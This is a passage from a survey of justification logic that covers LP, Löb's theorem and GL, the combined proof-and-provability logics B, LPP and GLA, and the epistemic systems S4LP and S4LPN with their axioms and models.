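This kind of self-reference risks being circular, because the statement contains the name of its own proof, and one would expect to fix a statement's meaning before choosing a proof of it. In the arithmetical interpretation, some number has to encode a proof of a statement about that same number. Artemov handled this with a fixed-point construction, the technique Gödel had used to build a sentence about its own provability. In 2014 Junhua Yu extended Kuznets's method to intuitionistic logic and showed that every realization of the intuitionistic theorem ¬¬(¬¬p → p) in LP needs self-referential constants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests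 that this may partly explain why earlier attempts to formalize the BHK interpretation failed. Those attempts tried to build up proofs step by step from simpler ones.

### Intuitionistic logics with □ and ◇

LP explains intuitionistic logic but is itself a classical logic. Intuitionistic versions of LP have existed for some time, partly to describe proofs in Heyting arithmetic, the intuitionistic counterpart of PA. Until recently, they had no explicit counterpart of ◇, the modality for possibility. In classical logic, ◇F is short for ¬□¬F, so terms for □ are enough. Intuitionistic negation is too weak for that definition, so ◇ needs its own axioms and terms.

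Kuznets, Sonia Marin and Lutz Straßburger introduced such terms in 2021, for a weak system called constructive modal logic. They called them satisfiers. If μ is a satisfier, μ:A says roughly that μ is a model in which A is true, so that A is at least consistent. Marin and Padhiar (2025), in *Justification Logic for Intuitionistic Modal Logic (Extended Technical Report)*, extended the approach to the stronger logic IK, in which more principles about ◇ hold. Their system JIK has three operations that involve satisfiers:

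- Propagation applies a proof inside a model: s:(A → B) → (μ:A → (s⋆μ):B).
- Disjoint union, μ ⊔ ν, does for models what + does for proofs.
- Local update makes a proof out of a conditional between a model and a proof: (μ:A → t:B) → (μ▷t):(A → B).

Only the third is new. It makes explicit the axiom (◇A → □B) → □(A → B), which IK has and constructive modal logic lacks. Marin and Padhiar proved a realization theorem for IK and for its extensions with factivity, positive introspection, or both. The extension with both is an intuitionistic S4. Their method follows Artemov's but uses derivations in nested sequents, which may contain further sequents in brackets that stand for □ and ◇.

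Marin, Padhiar and Shillito (2026), in *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically*, supplied the first models for JIK, proved completeness and gave a second proof of realization that uses the models. They also derive an example that mixes both sorts of term. If t justifies A → ((A → B) → B), then

μ:(A → B) → (s:A → ((t·s)⋆μ):B)

which makes explicit the modal theorem ◇(A → B) → (□A → ◇B). The second proof of realization covers IK only. Nor does JIK have anything like LP's interpretation in arithmetic, where terms stand for actual proofs. Marin and colleagues describe their readings of the operations as guidelines, which would need study in a theory such as Heyting arithmetic before they had a precise formal meaning.

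## Having a proof and being provable: the first combined logics, 1994 to 2009

A formal language with both □F and t:F existed ten years before anyone applied one to knowledge. Logicians built it for arithmetic, where t:F means that the number t encodes a proof of F in PA, and □F means that some number does. Written out, the two formulas are

Proof(t, F) and ∃x Proof(x, F)

Provability in a fixed theory, unlike knowledge, has a unique and unproblematic meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* observes. So instead of postulating t:F → □F, one can check whether PA proves it. PA does, in one step: if this number encodes a proof of F, then some number does.

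This □ is existential, and on that reading the connection axiom is trivial. The converse, □F → t:F, is false whenever F has a proof but t does not encode one. Assuming □F in PA does not let us find a suitable t either, since the number that witnesses □F may be nonstandard. The formula □F also has a universal reading because, by Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves F exactly when F is true in every model of PA, including the nonstandard ones.

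### What arithmetic settles about a given proof

PA can check whether a given number t encodes a proof of a given sentence F, and for this reason it proves t:F → F for each particular t. The same check gives two more laws:

- t:F → □t:F
- ¬t:F → □¬t:F

Whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. If t encodes a proof of F, then PA proves t:F and therefore □t:F. If it does not, then PA proves ¬t:F and therefore □¬t:F. In either case, PA proves both t:F → □t:F and ¬t:F → □¬t:F, because it proves the consequent of one and refutes the antecedent of the other.

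Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, bases ¬t:F → □¬t:F on the more general fact of Σ-completeness. A Σ-sentence is a claim that some number passes a mechanical test, and PA proves σ → □σ for every such σ. Both t:F and ¬t:F are equivalent to Σ-sentences, since a finite check decides whether t is a proof of F. The sentence □F is also a Σ-sentence, which gives □F → □□F. But ¬□F means that no number encodes a proof of F, which no finite check can establish.

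Negative introspection for □, ¬□F → □¬□F, fails. When F is ⊥, it means that if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. The purely explicit version, ¬t:F → s:(¬t:F), fails for the same reason that the operation ? has no counterpart among mathematical proofs. The mixed law ¬t:F → □¬t:F avoids both problems because each false claim about t has its own refutation, and □ does not require the refutations to be the same.

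Logicians call the schema φ → □φ the completeness principle, as *Intuitionistic and Constructive Modal Logics for Classical Modal Logicians* (2026) explains. A theory that validated the principle for every sentence would prove its own completeness. PA validates the principle for statements that a given number is, or is not, a proof of a given sentence, but not for the statement of its own consistency.

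### Löb's theorem

PA treats the factivity of □ very differently. In the 1950s Martin Löb proved that PA proves □F → F only when it proves F itself. A short argument for this uses the second incompleteness theorem, which also applies to theories that extend PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves □F → F.
2. Let T be PA with the extra axiom ¬F. By line 1, T proves ¬□F.
3. The sentence ¬□F says that PA does not prove F. This amounts to the consistency of T, because adding ¬F to PA produces a contradiction exactly when PA proves F. So T proves its own consistency.
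4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves F.

Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, describes Lev Beklemishev's Worm Principle as one of the applications of provability logic. A worm is a finite list of numbers that changes according to a fixed rule, losing its last number at some steps and growing at others. The principle, W for short, is that every worm eventually disappears. W is true, but PA does not prove it. No number encodes a proof of W, so for every number n, PA refutes n:W and therefore proves n:W → W. But by Löb's theorem, PA does not prove □W → W.

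The sentence □W → W is equivalent to "for every x, if x encodes a proof of W, then W". PA can prove this for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on by a separate computation, but it has no single proof that covers every x, including the nonstandard elements that x may range over.

The proof of Löb's theorem can itself be carried out in PA, and the result is Löb's principle:

□(□F → F) → □F

The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has Löb's principle as an axiom, together with closure under implication, positive introspection and necessitation. When F is ⊥, the principle means that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Solovay proved in 1976 that a modal formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves all its arithmetical translations.

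Solovay also axiomatized the modal principles that are always true of provability, whether or not PA proves them. The axioms are the theorems of GL together with □F → F, and modus ponens is the only rule. Every instance of □F → F is true because PA proves only true sentences, but PA does not prove every instance. The logic cannot include necessitation, because that rule would yield □(□⊥ → ⊥), which is false.

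The explicit and implicit notions also differ in how much arithmetic they need. Evan Goris proved a completeness theorem for LP in a weak theory of arithmetic, with polynomial-time operations on proofs. When Artemov surveyed the field in 2007, whether a corresponding result holds for GL was still a major open problem.

### Combined systems from B to LPP

Artemov introduced the first combined logic, B, in *Logic of proofs* (1994). It has no operations for building one proof from another. Its postulates are those of GL, the three laws t:F → F, t:F → □t:F and ¬t:F → □¬t:F, and a reflection rule by which F is a theorem if □F is. The rule is sound because PA proves □F only if F has a proof. Like necessitation, it applies only to theorems, so it does not yield □F → F.

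The connection axiom is missing from this list because B can derive it:

1. t:F → □t:F is an axiom.
2. □(t:F → F) follows from explicit factivity by necessitation.
3. □t:F → □F follows from line 2 by closure.
4. t:F → □F follows from lines 1 and 3.

Artemov proved that B is arithmetically complete, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas whose translations are all provable in PA. He also gave a procedure for deciding whether a formula is a theorem.

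In the same year Nogina developed a companion system, GrzB, and published a journal article on it in 1996. In GrzB, □F means "F is true and provable", so □F → F holds automatically. The modal logic of this reading is Grz, which is named after Andrzej Grzegorczyk and consists of S4 and the axiom □(□(F → □F) → F) → F. GrzB is arithmetically complete for this reading, but it also lacks operations on proofs. In *Logic of Strong Provability and Explicit Proofs*, Nogina (2008) added the operations of LP and proved completeness for the resulting system, GrzA.

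Combining GL with the whole of LP was harder, because the new system also had to have internalization. Besides modus ponens, its terms had to follow GL's necessitation and the reflection rule. Tatiana Sidon, who later published as Yavorskaya, solved the problem with two new operations:

- t:F → (⇑t):□F. Given a proof of F, ⇑ returns a proof that F is provable.
- t:□F → (⇓t):F. Given a proof that F is provable, ⇓ returns a proof of F.

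The first operation, ⇑, differs only slightly from the proof checker. The term !t proves that t is a proof of F, while ⇑t proves only that F has a proof. The second operation requires a search. If t proves that F is provable, then F has a proof, and a program that goes through all the numbers in order will eventually find one.

Sidon (1997), in *Provability logic with operations over proofs*, called the system MLP and showed that all finite extensions of its basic version are decidable and arithmetically complete. It became better known as LPP, the name used in the full account, *Logic of proofs and provability* (2001). There Yavorskaya also extended Artemov's result about the operations of LP by showing that, with ⇑ and ⇓ added, the list of operations is also complete for the language with □.

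### GLA: the same logic without new operations

In September 2004, according to the CUNY Graduate Center's *Past Seminars* (2004), Artemov presented joint work with Nogina that included a "minimal joint logic of proofs and formal provability" called LPGL. Nogina published such a logic in 2006 under the name GLA, for Gödel, Löb and Artemov. Its terms use only ·, + and !. Its axioms are those of GL and LP, with three more that connect the two:

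- t:F → □F
- ¬t:F → □¬t:F
- t:□F → F

The rules are modus ponens, necessitation and the reflection rule, and constants justify the axioms. The law t:F → □t:F is now a theorem, because the proof checker takes t:F to !t:(t:F), and the connection axiom then gives □t:F.

The connection axiom also makes ⇑ unnecessary. Let the constant a justify x:F → □F.

1. x:F → !x:(x:F), by the proof checker.
2. !x:(x:F) → (a·!x):□F, by application.
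3. x:F → (a·!x):□F, from lines 1 and 2.

The term a·!x can therefore replace ⇑x. Similarly, if b justifies x:□F → F, then b·!x can replace ⇓x. Interpreting b in arithmetic can still require a search for a proof of F, because the number assigned to b must encode a proof of x:□F → F. If x proves □F, then PA proves x:□F, so it can prove the conditional only if it also proves F.

The third connecting axiom would follow from the others:

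1. ¬□F → ¬t:□F, because t:□F → □F by factivity.
2. ¬t:□F → □¬t:□F, by the second connecting axiom.
3. □¬t:□F → □(t:□F → F), because a false "if" part makes a conditional true.
4. □F → □(t:□F → F), because a true "then" part does so too.
5. □(t:□F → F), from lines 1 to 4, since either □F or ¬□F holds.
6. t:□F → F, by the reflection rule.

Nogina keeps t:□F → F as an axiom because constants justify only axioms. Without a constant for this formula, the system would prove it but would have no term for internalizing the reflection rule.

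Exchanging the box and the term in this axiom gives □t:F → F, which PA does not always prove. For example, let F be ⊥. PA refutes t:⊥ for every t, so t:⊥ is provably equivalent to ⊥, and □t:⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. In t:□F → F, the number t is an actual proof that F is provable, whereas □t:F guarantees only that some number, possibly nonstandard, encodes a proof of t:F.

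The table below lists the laws for □ alone, for terms alone and for the two together. "Yes" means that PA proves every instance under a suitable interpretation of the proof checker.

| Law | □ alone | Terms alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factivity | □F → F: no | t:F → F: yes | t:□F → F: yes; □t:F → F: no |
| Positive introspection | □F → □□F: yes | t:F → !t:(t:F): yes | t:F → □t:F: yes |
| Negative introspection | ¬□F → □¬□F: no | ¬t:F → s:(¬t:F): no | ¬t:F → □¬t:F: yes |

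GLA is decidable and arithmetically complete for every finite constant specification. An infinite one may have no arithmetical interpretation, because one constant might have to stand for a proof of infinitely many axioms.

### How far terms can replace the boxes in Löb's principle

Löb's principle contains three boxes. In GLA, terms can replace the outer box of the "if" part and the box of the "then" part, while the inner one stays:

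x:(□F → F) → l(x):F

The term l(x) comes from the following derivation.

1. x:(□F → F) → (a·!x):□(□F → F), by the method that replaced ⇑.
2. c:(□(□F → F) → □F), by the constant rule for Löb's principle.
3. x:(□F → F) → (c·(a·!x)):□F, by application.
4. Write s for c·(a·!x). Then s:□F → (b·!s):F, by the method that replaced ⇓.
5. x:(□F → F) → (b·!s):F, from lines 3 and 4.

So l(x) is b·!(c·(a·!x)). Given an actual proof that the provability of F implies F, one can construct an actual proof of F. This is a constructive form of Löb's theorem.

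The inner box cannot be treated the same way. Suppose that for some terms u and v the formula x:(u:⊥ → ⊥) → v:⊥ were a theorem of GLA. By factivity v:⊥ implies ⊥, so ¬x:(u:⊥ → ⊥) would also be a theorem. It would remain a theorem with any term in place of x, including a constant c. This contradicts the constant rule, by which c justifies u:⊥ → ⊥, since that formula is an instance of explicit factivity whatever u is.

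The premise □F → F in Löb's principle is a strong assumption, since PA proves it only for sentences F that it proves. Replacing the box with a term turns the premise into u:F → F, which PA proves for every F. A fully explicit version of Löb's principle would therefore provide a proof of every sentence, including ⊥.

Franco Montagna asked which theorems of GL have a realization in GLA. LP already realizes those that are also theorems of S4, but GLA has constants for the axioms of provability, which might have made more theorems realizable. Goris proved in 2007 that they do not. According to Nogina, the theorem states that the realizable theorems of GL are exactly those that are also theorems of S4.

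The shared theorems include closure and positive introspection, which are the common axioms, but there are others. An example is

(□(□p → p) → □p) ∨ (□q → q)

GL and S4 both prove the disjunction of Löb's principle and □q → q, because GL proves the first half and S4 proves the second. Closure, positive introspection and necessitation alone do not prove it. We learn little about Löb's principle from realizing the disjunction, because the first half can contain any terms as long as the second becomes x:q → q, which is an axiom of LP.

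Goris's theorem concerns terms that stand for actual proofs. Shamkanov (2016), in *A realization theorem for the Gödel-Löb provability logic*, found a different justification logic that realizes all of GL. Fitting (2020), in *A Second GL Justification Logic*, gave another, called JGL, with the axiom scheme

t:(u:X₁ → X₂) → gl(t):X₃

Here gl is a new operation, and X₁, X₂ and X₃ must become the same modal formula when boxes replace their terms, but they need not be the same justification formula, which is unusual for an axiom of justification logic. JGL has no factivity axiom. If its terms stood for proofs in PA, there would be a proof t of u:⊥ → ⊥, and gl(t) would be a proof of ⊥. Fitting had no semantics for JGL in 2020, so it remained unclear what its terms justify.

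*Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) raises a more general objection, that the modal logic explicit proofs capture depends heavily on the language of terms. The match between S4 and LP would then reflect the chosen operations rather than provability itself. Goris's result partly answers this, since the additional constants of GLA do not capture any more of GL. Yavorskaya's result on operations also helps by showing that the list of operations is not arbitrary. But it covers only operations that a propositional modal formula can specify, so the dependence on language remains.

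Goris (2009), in *A modal provability logic of explicit and implicit proofs*, studied realization for formulas that contain both notions. His logic has two boxes, □ for formal provability and a second, written ■ here, for explicit proofs with their terms omitted. Its theorems are exactly the formulas that become theorems of GLA when suitable terms replace every ■. The connection axiom becomes ■F → □F, which is a theorem because x:F → □F is a theorem of GLA. The converse, □F → ■F, is not a theorem in general, because for an atomic statement p no term t makes □p → t:p a theorem of GLA.

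## S4LP: the axiom t:F → □F and what follows from it, 2004 to 2005

Artemov and Nogina had both built logics of □F and t:F for arithmetic before they applied the combination to knowledge in 2004. They started from Plato's definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In *Introducing justification into epistemic logic* (2005), they observe that modal logic and possible worlds represent truth and belief, but justification had no formal counterpart. They present Plato's three conditions as necessary for knowledge but do not need them to be sufficient, so they can add t:F to epistemic logic without defining knowledge.

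Artemov and Nogina also wanted a better account of logical omniscience. In a 2011 talk in Vienna, they described a mathematician who knows the axioms of PA and wonders whether there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. If the axioms settle the question, she already knows the answer implicitly. An awareness logic would attribute her ignorance to being unaware of the question. Artemov and Nogina reject this as plainly false, since she may be obsessed with it. She doesn't know the answer explicitly because, like the pupil, she lacks a proof.

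In their 2005 talk, Artemov and Nogina claimed that "evidence-based knowledge" is free of logical omniscience. This is true of t:F for a particular t, but not of □, which keeps all the laws of S4. Like Levesque, they kept the omniscient operator and added a more demanding one.

### From LPS4 to S4LP

The 2004 system was called LPS4. The CUNY Graduate Center describes it as an extension of S4 by the Logic of Proofs, with further principles connecting knowledge and justifications. At the time, Artemov and Nogina still explained it through arithmetic. They read t:F as "t is a proof of F" and □F as "F is true and provable", the reading Nogina had used for GrzB ten years earlier.

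The connection axiom and the principle ¬t:F → □¬t:F both hold on this reading, as they do when □F means only "F is provable".

However, S4 does not capture everything that is valid on this reading, since it does not prove Grzegorczyk's axiom. Consistent with this, Artemov and Nogina announced that LPS4 is decidable and complete with respect to possible-worlds models, but they announced completeness with respect to provability only for LPGL, where □F means just that F is provable.

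The following year Artemov and Nogina presented *On epistemic logic with justification* at a conference in Singapore and published the journal paper. The journal paper studies two systems, S4LP and S4LPN, and reads □F as "F is known". S4LP has one connecting axiom, t:F → □F, and S4LPN adds ¬t:F → □¬t:F. The arithmetical reading of 2004 supports both axioms, so it fits S4LPN more closely than S4LP. But S4LP is as old as LPS4, since *The Topology of Justification* (Artemov and Nogina 2008) cites the 2004 report for a proof that S4LP is complete.

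The change of reading matters more than the change of name, because it turns t:F → □F from a checkable fact about proofs into a postulate about evidence.

### The axioms

The formulas of S4LP are those of propositional logic, together with t:F and □F for every formula F and every term t. Terms have the same grammar as in LP. Since F can be any formula of the mixed language, a term can justify a statement about implicit knowledge, as in t:□F, and an agent can implicitly know something about her reasons, as in □t:F. The axioms are those of classical propositional logic and the following:

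- From S4: □(F → G) → (□F → □G), □F → F and □F → □□F.
- From LP: s:(F → G) → (t:F → (s·t):G), s:F → (s + t):F, t:F → (s + t):F, t:F → !t:(t:F) and t:F → F.
- Connection: t:F → □F.

The rules are modus ponens, necessitation for □, and the rule that introduces c:A when A is an axiom. In S4LP, constants justify the axioms of LP, the axioms of S4, and the connection axiom.

S4LP has no quantifiers, so it can represent the mathematician's question only as an unanalysed atomic statement. A first-order logic in the joint language came much later, when *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities* (2025) introduced FOLP□.

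One axiom on the list, explicit factivity (t:F → F), is redundant because it follows from t:F → □F and □F → F. Allowing misleading justifications therefore requires giving up t:F → □F or □F → F as well.

The mixed language also links reasons for F with reasons for □F. Let c justify x:F → □F and let d justify □F → F. Then the following are theorems:

- x:F → (c·!x):□F
- y:□F → (d·y):F

Anyone who has a reason x for F can construct a reason for the claim that she knows F, and from a reason for that claim she can construct a reason for F. The terms differ because the first construction involves checking x, while the second only applies factivity. GLA has similar conversions, but it needs t:□F → F as an extra axiom. In S4LP this formula is a theorem, since t:□F implies □F and □F implies F.

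### Knowing one's reason

The proof checker and the connection axiom together yield t:F → □t:F, as they do in GLA. The proof checker gives t:F → !t:(t:F), and the connection axiom gives !t:(t:F) → □t:F.

If t justifies F for an agent, then t justifies F in every situation compatible with what she knows (t:F → □t:F). The converse, □t:F → t:F, is an instance of factivity, so t:F and □t:F are equivalent.

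A different pair of axioms, connection (t:F → □F) and positive introspection (□F → □□F), gives t:F → □□F. This derivation does not use "!", and t does not appear in □□F. Suppose a historian knows from a photograph t that Lincoln was tall. By t:F → □□F, she knows that she knows it. This alone would allow her to consider it possible that the photograph is a forgery and that she knows his height only from books. But t:F → □t:F rules this out, because the photograph is then a justification in every situation she considers possible.

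The formula □t:F is also at least as strong as □□F. Necessitation turns the connection axiom into □(t:F → □F), and closure under implication then gives □t:F → □□F.

The principle t:F → □t:F can be disputed. Some philosophers hold that a reliable thermometer can give a person knowledge of the temperature even if she has no idea whether it is reliable. In S4LP the reading of such a thermometer does not count as a justification t, because she cannot rule out that the thermometer is worthless. Anyone who wants to count the reading as a justification must reject one of the two premises from which the principle is derived, the proof checker or the connection axiom. Rejecting the proof checker seems more natural, because it keeps the claim that the reading excludes other temperatures and denies only that the user can certify the reading.

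Conversely, if t:F → □t:F replaces the connection axiom and the rest of S4 and LP stays, t:F → □F follows from explicit factivity by necessitation and closure, exactly as in Artemov's early logic B.

### What depends on the proof checker

In *The Topology of Justification*, Artemov and Nogina separate the principles about t:F by removing the operations on terms. They read t:F as "test t confirms F" and interpret □ topologically, so □F is true at a point if F is true at all points close enough to it.

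Let the points be the possible lengths of a metal bar, and let F be "the bar is at least one metre long". F is true of a bar of exactly one metre, but some bars that differ from it by as little as you like are shorter. So □F is false at that point. Suppose a test confirms F there anyway. Its verdict is correct, but only just. Three systems treat such tests differently:

| System | Axioms added to S4 | What a test may confirm |
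|---|---|---|
| S4B0 | t:F → F | anything true at the point |
| S4B1 | t:F → □F | only what remains true at nearby points |
| S4B2 | t:F → F and t:F → □t:F | only what it also confirms at nearby points |

The example shows how much the connection axiom t:F → □F adds to factivity. A test must now be right about every case the agent considers possible, not only the actual one.

S4B1 does not prove t:F → □t:F. We can show this by assigning a new atomic statement q to each pair of a term t and a formula F, and reading t:F as □F ∧ q. The axiom t:F → □F then becomes □F ∧ q → □F, which is a tautology, but t:F → □t:F becomes □F ∧ q → □(□F ∧ q). If F is a tautology, this reduces to q → □q, which S4 does not prove, since an agent need not know every truth.

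Reading t:F as □F ∧ q gives Fagin and Halpern's definition of explicit belief, with q in place of awareness. So without operations on terms, the connection axiom gives a notion of explicit knowledge no richer than theirs. An agent can have t:F without knowing that she has it, just as she can be aware of a formula without knowing that she is. With "!" in the language, the connection axiom is enough to prove t:F → □t:F, and t:F can no longer be read simply as □F ∧ q.

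Ghari's *Labeled Sequent Calculus and Countermodel Construction for Justification Logics* (2014) treats S4LP as one of a large family of logics. Ghari combines a modal logic with a justification logic whenever the modal logic is the forgetful projection of the justification logic, always joining them with t:F → □F. The simplest case is KJ, which combines K with J and which Fitting and Artemov had considered earlier. KJ suits belief, where the axiom means that a person who accepts t as a reason for F also believes F, at least implicitly.

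In KJ, neither t:F → □F nor t:F → □t:F yields the other. Deriving the second from the first requires a proof checker, and deriving the first from the second requires factivity, but KJ has neither. An agent might therefore know that she has accepted t as a reason for F and still not believe F. This is a good argument for taking t:F → □F as the axiom, since it connects the explicit and implicit notions directly, whatever else one assumes about reasons.

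### Internalization in the mixed language

S4LP, like LP, has a term for each of its theorems. If every axiom of S4LP has a constant that justifies it, then for every theorem F there is a term p without variables such that p:F is also a theorem.

The proof is again by induction on the length of the derivation. Axioms, formulas c:A and uses of modus ponens work as in LP. Necessitation is the only new case. Suppose the last step derives □F from a theorem F.

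1. p:F is a theorem for some term p, by the induction hypothesis.
2. !p:(p:F), by the proof checker.
3. c:(p:F → □F), by the constant rule for the connection axiom.
4. (c·!p):□F, by application.

For example, the theorem □(□q → q) means that the agent knows that her own knowledge is factive. Let d justify the axiom □q → q, and let c justify d:(□q → q) → □(□q → q). Then c·!d justifies □(□q → q). The term records that the agent accepts factivity, checks her acceptance and infers that she knows factivity.

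The argument also covers derivations from assumptions, as in LP, but assumptions of the form s:G differ from those of the form □H. If F follows from s:G, then !s is already a reason for s:G. If F follows from □H, there is no such reason for □H, so one has to add a variable y and assume y:□H. For example, q ∨ r follows from □q, but its justification is (e·y):(q ∨ r), where e justifies the theorem □q → q ∨ r. This justification is available only to an agent who has a reason y for □q.

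Internalization makes the necessitation rule of S4LP redundant. Removing the rule leaves a smaller system with the axioms, the constants and modus ponens, and the cases carried over from LP still prove internalization for it. So if F is a theorem of the smaller system, then p:F is a theorem for some p, and the connection axiom gives □F. The smaller system is therefore closed under necessitation and has the same theorems as S4LP.

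In ordinary S4, the agent knows every theorem by the necessitation rule, which doesn't explain how she knows them. In S4LP, she knows every theorem because she accepts the axioms and can combine her reasons for them. This explanation requires a constant for every axiom. If the constant specification is empty, necessitation is needed again, and the agent implicitly knows every theorem without having a reason for any.

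The proof also shows that it matters which of the two connecting principles is the axiom. Ghari gives S4 + LP + (t:F → □t:F) as an alternative axiomatization of S4LP, provided that proofs use finite constant specifications or injective ones, in which no constant justifies two different axioms. Each system proves the other's connecting principle. But constants justify axioms, and t:F → □F is only a theorem of the alternative system. If it has no constant there, line 3 of the proof is unavailable and cannot be replaced.

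One can verify this with an artificial reading of □. Let t:F be true when t can be built as a justification of F from the constants and F is true. Let □G be true when G is true and has the form t:H or □H. Then:

- □(F → G) is always false, because F → G does not have the required form, so closure holds.
- □F → F and □F → □□F hold by the definition.
- t:F → □t:F holds because t:F has the required form.
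- □(q → q) is false, because q → q does not have it.

All the axioms of the alternative system are true on this reading, and so is everything that modus ponens derives from them. A term without variables can justify only formulas of this kind, so no such term justifies □(q → q), even though □(q → q) is a theorem by necessitation. Internalization therefore fails in the alternative system, and necessitation is not redundant there. The artificial reading fails in S4LP because a constant c justifies q → q, and □(q → q) follows from c:(q → q) by the connection axiom. The two systems are fully interchangeable only if the connection axiom has a constant in both.

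### S4LPN: knowing that a reason fails

S4LPN has all the axioms of S4LP and one more:

¬t:F → □¬t:F

If t does not justify F, the agent implicitly knows that it does not. Since S4LP already proves t:F → □t:F, an agent in S4LPN implicitly knows, for every term t and every formula F, whether t justifies F. Ghari uses this to replace both connecting axioms by one, again with a condition on constant specifications:

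□t:F ∨ □¬t:F

To recover t:F → □t:F, suppose t:F is true. Then □¬t:F is false, because □ is factive, so □t:F must be true. The same argument with t:F and ¬t:F exchanged gives ¬t:F → □¬t:F.

The new axiom is reasonable for mathematical proofs. If the pupil receives an argument with a gap, a line-by-line check would reveal it. She need not have carried out the check, because □ expresses implicit knowledge. She also does not need a justification term for the result. In this respect S4LPN is weaker than JT45, in which ?t must justify ¬t:F for every F that t does not justify.

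Testimony is harder to model in S4LPN. Suppose a witness tells a traveller that her train left at noon (F). It did, but the witness was asleep and guessed, so his testimony t does not justify F. The traveller cannot tell that he was asleep, and in one of the situations she considers possible, he watched the train leave and t does justify F. Then ¬t:F is true and □¬t:F is false. S4LPN excludes this case, so it suits only evidence whose failures the agent could discover by inspecting it.

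S4LP permits the case, but it introduces an asymmetry. If the witness did watch the train leave, so that t:F is true, then t:F → □t:F requires the traveller to know that the testimony is good, and so to be able to rule out that he was asleep. She can therefore recognize good testimony when she has it, but may be unable to recognize bad testimony. The world with the attentive witness is accessible from the one with the sleeping witness, but not the other way round.

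The asymmetry disappears if □ satisfies negative introspection, ¬□F → □¬□F. In that case the additional axiom of S4LPN is a theorem:

1. ¬t:F → ¬□t:F, because □ is factive.
2. ¬□t:F → □¬□t:F, by negative introspection.
3. □¬□t:F → □¬t:F, because t:F → □t:F is a theorem.
4. ¬t:F → □¬t:F, from lines 1 to 3.

So S4LPN lies between S4LP and the combination of S5 with LP. Its agent knows which reasons she lacks, but may not know which facts she does not implicitly know. Fitting also considered S5LPN, which adds negative introspection for □ to S4LPN. In S5LPN, ¬t:F → □¬t:F does not need to be an axiom, because it follows by the derivation above.

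S4LP itself does not prove ¬t:F → □¬t:F, which can be confirmed by extending the forgetful projection to the mixed language. The extended projection replaces every "t:" with □ and leaves the existing boxes alone. It turns every theorem of S4LP into a theorem of S4, but it turns ¬t:F → □¬t:F into ¬□F → □¬□F, which S4 does not prove for every F.

The table compares both systems with GLA, in which □F means that F is provable in PA.

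| Principle | GLA | S4LP | S4LPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| t:F → □F | axiom | axiom | axiom |
| t:F → □t:F | theorem | theorem | theorem |
| ¬t:F → □¬t:F | axiom | not provable | axiom |
| □F → F | not provable | axiom | axiom |
| □t:F → F | not provable | theorem | theorem |
| ¬□F → □¬□F | not provable | not provable | not provable |

### The converse

The axiom t:F → □F means that explicit knowledge is included in implicit knowledge. It does not imply that people know more implicitly than explicitly, since the two could coincide.

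The forgetful projection shows that S4LP allows explicit and implicit knowledge to coincide. Replacing every "t:" with □ turns both the connection axiom and its converse, □F → t:F, into □F → □F. One could therefore add □F → t:F to S4LP for all terms t and formulas F without contradiction. The resulting logic would describe an agent for whom any reason justifies everything she implicitly knows. This is absurd as an account of reasons, but the axioms of S4LP don't rule it out.

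The converse holds for theorems in a certain sense. If □F is a theorem of S4LP, then so is F, by factivity, and internalization provides a term p such that p:F is a theorem. So an agent who has constants for all axioms has a justification for everything she knows by logic alone. Implicit and explicit knowledge can differ only for statements that are not theorems, such as "it is not snowing". For these statements, □F is an assumption, and the question is whether t:F follows from it.

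The claim that implicit knowledge can exceed explicit knowledge therefore requires a separate proof that, for an atomic statement q, no term t makes □q → t:q a theorem. When the constant specification is empty, we can prove this by reading every formula of the form t:F as false. All the axioms of S4LP remain true, because each axiom about terms is a conditional with some t:F in its "if" part. But □q → t:q becomes equivalent to ¬□q, which S4 does not prove.

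This argument describes only the complete sceptic, who has no reasons for anything. Once constants justify the axioms, formulas such as c:(q → q) are theorems, so one can no longer read every t:F as false. The general result needs models in which an agent has some reasons and lacks others, and Fitting's evidence functions make such models possible.

Even then, no formula of S4LP means "F has a justification" or "F has none", because the language has variables for justifications but no quantifiers over them. The formula □F ∧ ¬t:F means that the agent implicitly knows F and that t is not her reason. Expressing that she has no reason at all requires denying t:F for every term t, which takes infinitely many formulas.

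## Models of the combined logic and how they separate □F from t:F, 2005 to 2012

Most of the parts needed to model an agent who has some reasons and lacks others existed before S4LP. Mkrtychev's *Models for the logic of proofs* (1997) introduced evidence functions for LP alone. Melvin Fitting combined them with possible worlds in a 2003 report and a 2005 article.

### One-world models for LP

A Mkrtychev model describes a single situation. It makes each atomic statement true or false, and its evidence function assigns to each term t the set of formulas for which t counts as evidence. The formula t:F is true if and only if t is evidence for F and F is true.

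A term t can be evidence for a false statement F, but then t:F is false, so factivity holds. The evidence function must respect the operations on terms. For example, if s is evidence for F → G and t is evidence for F, then s·t must be evidence for G.

One-world models are enough for LP, in the sense that every formula true in all of them is a theorem. Suppose that F is not a theorem. The following steps produce a model in which F is false:

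1. The set {¬F} is consistent, which means that LP derives no contradiction from it. Extend it to a maximal consistent set Γ, which contains either G or ¬G for every formula G.
2. Make an atomic statement true if it belongs to Γ, and let t be evidence for G if t:G belongs to Γ. The axioms of LP guarantee that this evidence function respects the operations.
3. By induction on the length of formulas, the true formulas are exactly the members of Γ. If t:G is in Γ, then G is in Γ by factivity, so G is true and t is evidence for it. If t:G is not in Γ, then t is not evidence for G, so t:G is false.
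4. Since ¬F is in Γ, F is false.

Mkrtychev used one-world models to prove that LP is decidable, and other logicians used them to study how hard it is to decide. Fitting gives the results in his 2005 tutorial. Deciding whether a formula is a theorem of S4 is PSPACE-complete, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Roman Kuznets showed in 2000 that the problem for LP, with every constant justifying every axiom, is in Π₂ᵖ, a class within PSPACE that logicians believe is smaller. In this respect, reasoning about named reasons seems easier than reasoning about □.

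S4LP is not complete with respect to one-world models. In such a model, the actual situation is the only one compatible with what the agent knows, so □F has the same truth value as F. The formula q → □q is therefore true in every one-world model, but S4LP does not prove it.

### Fitting models

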